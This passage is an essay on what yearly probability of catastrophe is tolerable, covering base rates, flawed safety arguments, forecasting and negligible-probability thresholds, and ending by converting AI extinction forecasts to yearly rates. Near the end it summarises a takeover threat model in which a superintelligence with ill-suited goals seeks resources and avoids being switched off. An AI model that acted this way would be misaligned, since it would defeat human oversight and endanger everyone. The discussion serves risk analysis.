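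In Steinhardt's data, an event that kills ten times as large a share of humanity is about a tenth as likely. If this pattern held up to 100%, the chance of an event that kills everyone would be 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. That is close to the test value, but the extrapolation is hard to defend. No event in the data came anywhere near killing everyone, and the factors that limit a disaster may change as it grows. Steinhardt notes, for example, that a disease that kills too many of its hosts runs out of people to infect.

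In the fossil record, species last about a million years on average, which implies a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in a million, 250 times lower than 1 in 4,000. But between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, 34% of mammal species disappeared, partly because humans hunted them. That is a yearly rate of about 1 in 100,000 per species. The base rate for human extinction could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in a million, depending on which past events we consider similar.

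The historical record also has gaps. Steinhardt's list includes only six events of the 1% size from before 1500, presumably because nobody recorded the others. Such disasters have been rare since about 1960, perhaps because of better food production and fewer major wars, or perhaps by luck.

The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that past data are mostly unreliable in the range that matters for extinction. The number of deaths a technology has caused so far is weak evidence of what a later version could do, or how society would respond to it. This is a good reason to distrust a low base rate for a new danger, but it doesn't establish a higher one.

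### When the argument for safety is wrong

Suppose a safety report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To get the full probability, we have to add the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens anyway:

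P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives P(X|A), the chance that the catastrophe happens (X) if the argument is sound (A). It can't give P(A), the chance that the argument is sound, or P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if it isn't, because an argument can't fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken.

Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at about one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-4 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/4, or 1 in 4,000, to the one in a billion, so the total is about 1 in 4,000. If the catastrophe did happen, the report would be about 250,000 times as likely to have been flawed as to have been sound.

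The 1-in-4 figure is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the example that Ord and colleagues use) | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

Correcting for a possible flaw in a report matters most when the report's estimate of the risk is tiny. If a report put the risk at 10%, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw would hardly change that estimate.

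*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk at Oxford in which the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Winning the British Lotto jackpot five times in a row, with one ticket each time, is more likely than that. Even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that the argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was, the total risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is ten billion trillion times as high. The physics may well be right, but nobody can be sure enough of any calculation to claim 10⁻⁴⁰ as the overall risk.

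An estimate of a very small probability can be reliable when people know exactly how the event comes about. Lotteries stay in business because their organisers correctly calculate chances far below one in a million.

### How often scientists get it wrong

Ord and colleagues collected several kinds of evidence on how often scientific work contains mistakes. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher still, because a paper can be wrong without anyone noticing or retracting it.

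People make mistakes in simple arithmetic too. Hospital studies imply that about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a risk analyst gets a simple calculation wrong. The exploding-star argument about Brookhaven's collider has around 30 steps. Even if the chance of a mistake were only 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the argument's upper limit on the yearly risk.

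These rates should be discounted somewhat, because a rounding error in a medical paper rarely reverses its conclusion and physics may have fewer errors than medicine. Hostile experts also read a controversial safety report much more closely than most papers. But physicists have made serious mistakes even when the stakes were high. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left out the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

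Sometimes an estimate is wrong because the theory behind it is incomplete. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity also heats the Earth, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

### Does the formula make everything look dangerous?

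The obvious objection to the formula is that the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is a guess, and anyone who wants a frightening answer can choose a high number. We can't strictly prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the same reasoning might seem to rule out dropping pencils.

Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. That answer works for pencils but is less helpful for a collider, where people have described a possible mechanism, though they think it very unlikely.

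For colliders, they calculate how small the guess would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If we accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths out of a population of 6.5 billion, the total risk must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume such a low number without a further argument.

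This seems too demanding. If an argument is flawed, we should go back to what we would have believed without it. A 1-in-4 chance of disaster is a reasonable estimate when someone wrongly claims to have defused a bomb. For a new collider, most physicists would have put the risk very low before anyone wrote a safety report. An engineer who finds an error in the calculations for an old bridge doesn't conclude that it has a 1-in-4 chance of falling down. But Ord and colleagues are right to ask scientists to defend a low number openly instead of leaving the term out, which treats it as zero.

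A second, independent argument helps a lot, which answers the objection that the situation is hopeless because no argument is completely safe from error. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total in the worked example falls from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 4 million. CERN's layers of argument about black holes have this advantage. The calculation fails if one mistake would undermine both arguments, just as it would for a reactor's backup generators if one fault could disable them both.

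The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and we should believe the report's estimate of 1 in a billion. Even then, the 10% chance that they are right to raise the estimate to 1 in a million gives a total of about 1 in 10 million.

### The dispute over nuclear war

Forecasters disagree about whether uncertainty pushes a tiny estimate upwards in the case of nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median superforecaster's estimate for human extinction through nuclear war works out at about 1 in 280,000 a year until 2050, and the median specialist's at about 1 in 23,000. Both are well below the test value.

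Some forecasters think even these numbers are much too high. They multiply a 1.3% yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon, a 4% chance that the resulting war leaves the world without enough food, and a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage kills everyone. This gives about 1 in 2 billion a year. They accept that they may have overlooked something, but argue that whatever they missed could lower the risk as easily as raise it. We can also be confident about some outcomes in very complicated systems, such as that no human body will grow ten metres tall.

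Their critics reply that a best guess must average over everything we consider possible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 90% chance that it is practically zero. The average is then 1 in a million, even though the true risk is most likely practically zero. We also know about human height from billions of people, but nobody has seen a large nuclear war.

The critics are right about the average, because a probability can't be less than zero. When an estimate is close to zero, unknown factors can lower it only slightly but raise it a great deal. The sceptics can fairly answer that the 10% is a guess too. But their own calculation has an equally weak step, since the one in a million comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species. We can't infer from that lifespan how likely people are to survive a worldwide famine.

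### Can we compare a judgement with an accident rate?

Some people object to comparing any judged probability with a measured one. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this scepticism to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, who doubted that unique events could have probabilities. Others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that deciding which events to group together always takes judgement. Even the rate of one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years depends on whether Fukushima counts as one event or three.

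The case for treating measured and judged risks alike is strongest when a decision can't wait. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against launching in cold weather. They had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The paper argues that risk managers constantly have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, so the difference between a measured risk and a judged one is a matter of degree.

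Choosing precautions against a catastrophe seems to require some judgment of how likely it is, even if nobody gives a number. The writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors have called research on superforecasting a "masquerade" because of its treatment of extreme events. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors question whether Taleb's side can justify extreme precautions without tacitly judging how likely such events are. It is hard to see how they could. Someone who wants to ban a dangerous experiment, but not pencils, has already judged that the experiment is more likely to cause a disaster.

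Narayanan and Kapoor argue the opposite in an essay about AI. They accept that a private person may act on a hunch, but argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to the people affected. If a forecaster can't explain a number, the government can't either. A nuclear regulator can ask a plant's owner to show where each failure rate came from, have other engineers repeat the calculation, and refuse a licence if the answers are poor. Forecasters in a tournament don't have to defend their numbers in this way.

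Official numbers can still be badly wrong. Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the *Challenger* accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is far closer to the engineers' rough estimate than to the official one.

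When we must decide immediately, a 1-in-4,000 chance should count the same whether it comes from accident records or careful judgement, provided it is our best estimate. The source matters more when we can wait, because new evidence is much more likely to change an estimate based on judgement. It is therefore usually worth spending more to investigate such an estimate before taking the risk.

It also matters who has the burden of proof. The owner of a nuclear plant must show that the risk is low before starting the reactor. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on whoever wants to restrict an activity. When the evidence is too weak to establish any number, the nuclear rule stops the activity and Narayanan and Kapoor's rule lets it go ahead.

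### How well do forecasters do with rare events?

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they rate at 25% happen about 25% of the time. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) checked this on the forecasting website Metaculus, using 775 events with a fixed date, such as an election, and 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. Among events rated at 25%, 23.2% of those with a fixed date happened, compared with only 17.1% of the others.

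This finding suggests that forecasts of catastrophes may run too high, since most catastrophes could happen at any time. The paper's explanation is that forecasters care about when they get their reward, and an early event settles the question early. However, the comparison included only forecasts between 1% and 99%. Even a 1% chance is forty times as high as 1 in 4,000, so the results don't show how well anyone forecasts an event that unlikely.

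Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual scoring rules can't detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. With events of every probability from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under one common rule, and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

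They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable", which goes too far. The numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred is rare enough to separate the two forecasters, and an overall score mixes it with the rest. Someone could test the rare events alone. By the rule of three, if a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance and none of them happens, 1% was probably too high. The same test for forecasts of 1 in 4,000 would need about 12,000 events. That is a lot of work, but possible for events such as rare accidents. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting accidents might not carry over to forecasting the end of the world.

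The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Simple algorithms also did well, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so comparing forecasters' records can't settle the disagreement about extinction.

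The wording of a question can change the answer enormously. When the institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer to one version was 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million for another version, which asked for odds and listed examples such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee thought the wording probably influenced the tournament's participants less, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities.

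The participants still disagreed widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the 95th-percentile forecast with the 5th-percentile forecast, after leaving out zeros. The higher was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the lower, depending on the category.

Averaging can make such forecasts look more settled than they are. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors include so many extreme values that an average may never stabilize as more forecasts are added. If 99 people put a danger at one in a million and one person puts it at 2.5%, the average is about 1 in 4,000, although nobody in the group gave that estimate.

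## Is there a probability small enough to ignore?

Even a reliable estimate of 1 in 4,000 is hard to use, because most people have little sense of how it differs from 1 in 400 or 1 in 40,000. Many treat all such probabilities as zero, and some philosophers have argued that this is right below a certain threshold. The thresholds they propose range from 1 in 10,000 down to about 1 in 2 quadrillion, so a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000 is above all of them.

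### Chemical plants that seemed equally safe

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested whether people can tell small probabilities apart. Each group of participants read about a chemical plant with a different chance of a serious accident. According to a 2002 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, people responded in much the same way to 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. They also hardly distinguished between 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000, a range that includes 1 in 4,000. In each set, the highest probability was about a hundred times the lowest.

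The researchers also tested whether comparing the plant with other risks, such as fatal car accidents, helped. They concluded that people need fairly rich context. People seemed to need comparison scenarios at known points on the probability scale, so that they could draw on their own feelings about those risks. This is because some numbers mean little in isolation. Someone who knows nothing about diamonds can't say whether half a carat is large until they see a few others. For 1 in 4,000, useful comparisons are a year of American road traffic, which carries a little under half the risk, and a year of motorcycling, which carries nearly three times as much.

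People don't always look for the probability or use it when they have it. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) describes a study of risky business decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for information about probabilities. Another group was given precise probabilities, but fewer than 20% of its members mentioned the word "probability" when explaining their thinking. In insurance experiments, many people offered nothing for cover against an unlikely loss.

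Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, suggest that people may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. Alternatively, they suggest, each extra dollar of loss may bother people less than the one before, which would also make rare, ruinous losses seem less worth insuring.

If people have a threshold for ignoring a risk, it isn't stable. The review *Kahneman’s Insights for Climate Risks* cites a Swiss study in which people gave the chance of a flood too much weight and a Dutch study in which they gave a very low chance too little. People also often neglect a rare disaster before it happens and overestimate the risk of another one afterwards, according to *High impact low probability events*. Before the 1984 leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, chemical companies had thought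 such an accident too unlikely to worry about.

### Buffon's healthy man

In 1777 the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon argued that a reasonable person should treat any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero (translated into English by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*). He based this level on the fear of death, which he took to be the strongest fear people have. In his mortality tables, he found odds of 10,189 to 1 against a 56-year-old man dying within the next 24 hours, and a healthy man of that age doesn't worry about dying today.

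Buffon applied the rule to hopes as well. In his view, a man holding one ticket in a lottery with one prize and ten thousand losing tickets has no reason to hope. If the man bought a ticket every day, Buffon would bet him at even odds that he would die before he won.

The historian Edward Gibbon agreed that people ignore such chances but attributed this to thoughtlessness. In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, he imagines a public lottery that picks someone to die immediately. If our name were on one of the ten thousand tickets, he asks, "should we be perfectly easy?" Most of us would not be, although the risk is the same as the one Buffon's healthy man ignores. Gibbon's reply seems to refute the idea that a risk is negligible if people ignore it.

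Buffon considered a similar objection, that when a friend leaves money with us for safekeeping, we write a note about it the same day in case we die. He answered that we do this for the friend's peace of mind and not because we fear death. This weakens his case, because it implies that a small chance of death can be worth acting on for someone else's sake, and anyone who decides whether to accept a worldwide danger is also acting on behalf of other people.

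Buffon's contemporaries also disagreed about the number. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wrote to him in 1762 that 1 in 100,000 would be better, because the mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. The Marquis de Condorcet used a different method and reached 1 in 144,768. Buffon's own method would now give a much lower probability than it gave him, because a 56-year-old man in England has roughly a 1-in-60,000 chance of dying on a given day.

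*On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old actuarial treatise, calls the fraction "arbitrary" and doesn't discuss it further. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and his co-authors quote, thought there was usually no good theoretical reason to pick 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10 billion. But he didn't see this as an objection to rounding down, because he thought it unacceptable to insist that tiny differences between tiny probabilities must always be taken seriously.

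### Why anyone wants a cut-off

Under the standard theory of rational choice, we should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which we calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The theory works well for most decisions but has strange consequences when outcomes have tiny probabilities and huge values.

An eighteenth-century puzzle, the St. Petersburg game, shows the problem. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 1 écu (a French coin) if the first heads comes on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. The first possibility adds 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 écus to the average prize, the second adds 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, and each of the infinitely many others also adds 0.5. The average prize is therefore infinite, and a player should pay any price to take part. Buffon had a child play the game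 2,048 times, and the average prize was 4.91 écus.

If we ignore every result with a chance below 1 in 10,000, only the first thirteen are left and the game is worth 6.5 écus. Buffon and others liked this solution because it gives a sensible price.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends the same approach. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes make choices that are highly likely to leave them needlessly poor and close to death. He concludes that they should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Monton thinks the cut-off is partly up to each person, and sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of 51 heads in a row. With that cut-off, the St. Petersburg game is worth 25 écus.

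Using Buffon's cut-off means ignoring a 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies, which amounts to 820,000 expected deaths. At Monton's much lower cut-off, the same calculation gives about four millionths of one death.

His other example is Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits the mugging to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 and Nick Bostrom in 2009. In it, a stranger asks for £10 and threatens to use magic powers to kill a trillion trillion people in another universe if we refuse. If we think there is a one in a billion billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected deaths from refusing are a million, so it seems we should pay. If we thought the chance was lower, he could threaten more people.

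One reply is that a bigger threat is less believable. If our estimate of the chance falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises, the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. Another reply is that a different stranger might threaten the same harm if we do pay. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on the probabilities happening to have the right values, whereas a cut-off lets us ignore the mugger's threat immediately.

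Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism, which Petra Kosonen defines in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, in the section *Tiny probabilities of great value*. Fanaticism is the view that, for any good outcome we could have for certain and any probability above zero, there is some better outcome so good that we should prefer that probability of getting it. It implies that we should give up a certain Utopia for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently improved one. Anyone who accepts this would base almost every decision on remote possibilities and neglect people who certainly need help now.

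### The argument for fanaticism

The best argument for this unattractive view proceeds in small steps. A 99% chance of saving a thousand people seems clearly better than saving ten for certain. A chance of about 98% of saving a hundred thousand seems better still. Each step multiplies the number saved by a hundred and the chance of saving them by 0.99. After 1,375 steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, though the number who might be saved is unimaginably large. If every option is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

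Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that this leaves three possibilities, all uncomfortable. We can be "reckless" and accept the last option. We can be "timid" and reject one of the steps. Or we can deny that "better than" carries along the chain, so that C need not be better than A even if B is better than A and C is better than B. Parallel problems arise for bad outcomes, where the question is whether a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger disaster is always worse than a likelier, smaller one.

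Someone who uses Buffon's cut-off is timid. An option that could save many people goes from enormously valuable to worthless when its chance of success falls from just above 1 in 10,000 to just below it, and no increase in the number saved can compensate. This is hard to believe, but so is the opposing view that we should leave ten people to die for a one-in-a-million chance of saving others. I know of no version of either view that makes its worst case look acceptable.

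A cut-off can also make a person's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose a machine has a 1-in-8,000 chance of causing a disaster, but only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the chance of disaster is 1 in 16,000, so a follower of Buffon won't pay even £1 to repair the machine. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 1 in 8,000, and she may now be willing to pay £1,000 for the same repair. She could have predicted this and saved money by paying early.

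Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may accept a large risk from a medicine after weighing it against the benefit. Someone who ignores a small risk leaves it out before weighing anything, and so never finds out whether it would have been cheap to prevent. They also object that using a cut-off can mean ignoring a death that is certain to happen. If a company picks one of its 20,000 customers at random and fatally poisons them, one person is certain to die, but each customer's risk is only 1 in 20,000, which is below Buffon's level and would therefore be ignored.

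### A chance divided into days

The most practical problem with a cut-off is that we can make almost any risk small enough to ignore by dividing it up.

| Period | Chance at a constant 1 in 4,000 per year | With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 1 in 126 billion | ignored |
| One day | 1 in 1.5 million | ignored |
| One month | 1 in 48,000 | ignored |
| One year | 1 in 4,000 | counted |
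| One century | 1 in 40 | counted |

Under Buffon's cut-off, the danger counts only when it is measured over at least 146 days. A government that decided each day whether to tolerate it for one more day would always ignore it, yet would run a 2.5% risk over a century. Buffon's own example has the same flaw, because his 56-year-old had about a 1-in-28 chance of dying within the year, which was high enough to justify making a will.

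Someone using Monton's much lower cut-off would also ignore the same danger, but only over periods shorter than about 63 millionths of a second. Nobody makes decisions that often, so for a danger of this size the problem is only theoretical.

Outcomes, like periods of time, can be divided until each part is unlikely enough to ignore. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If there are 100,000 equally likely results, the game pays about $50,000 on average, and the player can lose at most $1. But each result has a chance of only 1 in 100,000, so someone who ignores every result with a chance below 1 in 10,000 would ignore all of them and see no reason to play. A catastrophe can be divided in the same way, into a war that starts on Monday over one border, a war that starts on Tuesday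 over another, and thousands of other versions, each with a chance below the threshold.

### Repairs and their costs

The obvious way to handle small risks that add up over time is to apply the cut-off to the whole course of action. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes this approach to seat belts. Wearing one isn't fanatical, even though the chance of a crash on any one trip is minute, because it reduces the driver's overall risk. This reasoning doesn't imply that people should make large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance of something wonderful.

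This rule works well enough for a driver, whose lifetime has a natural limit. For humanity, we would have to choose how far ahead to look. A constant danger of one in a billion a year adds up to 1 in 10,000 over 100,000 years, so over a long enough period the rule would let us ignore almost no recurring danger. If we choose a shorter period to avoid this, the cut-off becomes arbitrary again.

We can deal with divided outcomes by ranking all the results from worst to best and discarding only the extremes at each end, up to the chosen probability. In Pruss's game, this removes a few very low and very high prizes and leaves the average almost unchanged. Dividing a war into thousands of versions doesn't matter either, because equally bad versions are next to each other in the ranking. But this method always discards the worst results, so if the chance of everyone dying is below the cut-off, we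 would ignore it, however cheap it would be to prevent.

Others set no fixed probability threshold. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, starts from stochastic dominance, a very modest rule under which we reject an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Alone, the rule seems too weak because it appears to allow extremely reckless and extremely cautious choices. But most of what matters in the world doesn't depend on our decision, and we are very uncertain how it will turn out. Once we add that uncertainty to each option, the one with the higher expected value often dominates in ordinary cases. This happens much less easily when the higher expected value depends on a minuscule chance of an astronomical payoff.

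So the rule can require us to take ordinary good bets while allowing us to refuse the mugger. This is probably the most attractive compromise, because its threshold for ignoring a probability comes from an independent principle rather than a mortality table. However, the threshold changes with how uncertain we are about the rest of the world, and the rule still allows us to pay the mugger.

Another option is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. The mugger then can't always make up for a lower probability by naming more victims. But near the limit, a disaster that kills twice as many people might count as only slightly worse.

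Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that it is sometimes reasonable to round a very small probability to zero, because our evidence usually isn't precise enough to distinguish a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion. Rounding avoids pretending to know more than we do. But it could make a danger nobody has studied look safer than one that scientists have measured carefully, which would reward people for not studying dangers.

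### Is 1 in 4,000 this kind of probability?

We made up the mugger's one-in-a-billion-billion chance because there is no evidence for estimating it. A 1-in-4,000 chance is 250 trillion times as high. People base decisions on chances smaller than 1 in 4,000. An Australian court expected a surgeon to mention a 1-in-14,000 chance of blindness, and American launch rules limit each person's risk to 1 in a million.

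Insurers can't ignore such chances either. Some golf tournaments offer a car for a hole in one and buy insurance to cover the prize. An average amateur has about a 1-in-12,500 chance on each attempt. An insurer that followed Buffon would treat this chance as zero and charge nothing, but it would pay for about eight cars over 100,000 attempts.

A small chance of catastrophe can matter even though the world can end only once. Insurers and regulators may care about small chances because they deal with so many cases, but Maree Whitaker, who had one good eye, faced the risk from that operation only once and still had reason to want to know about it. A yearly danger also recurs, and at 1 in 4,000 it adds up to about 2% over a lifetime.

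*Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses the worry that if tiny probabilities matter, people could prohibit almost anything by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. Part of its answer is that we have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern. This helps us tell an engineer's warning from a mugger's threat, but it can't settle a dispute between experts.

The chance that a catastrophe happens also differs from the chance that a particular action prevents it. Suppose a charity could remove one millionth of a 1-in-4,000 danger for one year. Its chance of saving the world that year would be 1 in 4 billion, which is small enough to remind many people of Pascal. But the expected benefit would be about two lives, counting only people now alive, and the charity could compare that with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. If it also counted trillions of future people, the expected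 benefit would be much larger, but the objection to fanaticism would have more force because the estimate would depend on a guess about how long humanity will last. A government that could remove half the danger, by contrast, would have a 1-in-8,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe each year, which is about the same as an average American's annual chance of dying on the roads.

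## What follows when these thresholds are applied to advanced AI?

Widely quoted forecasts of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity, when converted to yearly rates, range from about a fifth of the 1-in-4,000 test value to more than forty times it. The lowest forecast would meet the British limit for the risk to one member of the public, but all of them would exceed a limit that becomes stricter as the number of possible victims grows.

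The comparison became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that tries to make AI systems follow human intentions, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios adds that almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

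In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström explains the reasoning behind such fears. He thinks companies may soon build a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at the kinds of thinking needed to take control of the world. If its developers fail to give it goals that suit humanity, it could come into conflict with people and win, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. Others worry more about people using AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids.

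### Estimates on one scale

If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year. The table converts other forecasts the same way. The 2022 figures come from the forecasting tournament described earlier, whose results Hadshar wrote up with the organisers. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026.

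| Forecaster | Event | Chance given | Chance per year | Relative to 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | more than 10% | more than 1 in 95 | more than 42 times |
| Median AI expert, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | 1.6 times |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | a fifth |
| Median AI expert, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% | 1 in 700 | 5.7 times |
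| Median AI expert, 2026, if AI progress is slow | The same | 2% | 1 in 3,700 | 1.1 times |

The slow-progress forecast gives a yearly probability close to 1 in 4,000, but for a smaller disaster. If that disaster killed exactly a tenth of humanity, each person's risk would be about 27 micromorts a year, compared with 250 for a yearly 1-in-4,000 chance that everyone dies.

Assuming a constant rate is also crude. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, or about 1 in 450 a year until then, which is higher than the average annual risk to 2100.

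Some of the best-known estimates can't go in the table. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given an estimate of 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neither estimate, as quoted, specifies a time period, and things could go very badly without anyone dying. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* quotes a December 2024 survey in which the middle half of researchers gave answers between 1% and 25%, but the question combined extinction with "extreme disempowerment".

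The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, or about 1 in 48 a year. We can learn very little about extinction from these estimates, because they also cover much smaller disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, for example, cost more than $100 billion.

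The superforecasters' 1 in 20,000 is half the British limit on individual risk and about fifty times the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable. A nuclear plant with that level of risk could operate, but its owner would have to keep making it safer wherever the cost was reasonable. The superforecasters' figure is also about 40 million times the British limit for large accidents, if that limit is extended to 8.2 billion deaths. Someone who trusts the superforecasters and cares only about individual risk can therefore call the danger tolerable, but Hubinger's figure is too high even by that standard, at over a hundred times the individual limit.

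### Refineries, skyscrapers and a taxi

In an essay MIRI published in December 2025, a former ExxonMobil engineer assesses AI with the kind of risk matrix that refineries use. He starts with the worst credible outcome, which at a refinery might be an exploding reactor but not a meteor strike. For AI he chooses extinction and puts its likelihood at 5% to 10%, the median answers in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. An ordinary matrix has no box for an outcome that severe and that likely. He writes that a mature industry would stop operations immediately if it faced a risk of this size.

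He admits the comparison is rough, because 5% is a total for the whole field, while a refinery's limits apply to one danger at one site for one year. He also leaves out the benefits of AI.

The first of these problems matters a lot. If a 5% risk is spread evenly over a century and divided among five companies, each company's share is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is roughly the risk of killing one worker that a well-run refinery accepts. The engineer's conclusion still holds only because extinction would kill 8.2 billion people rather than one. It depends much more on the view that more deaths are worse than on whether the survey's answer was 5% or 10%.

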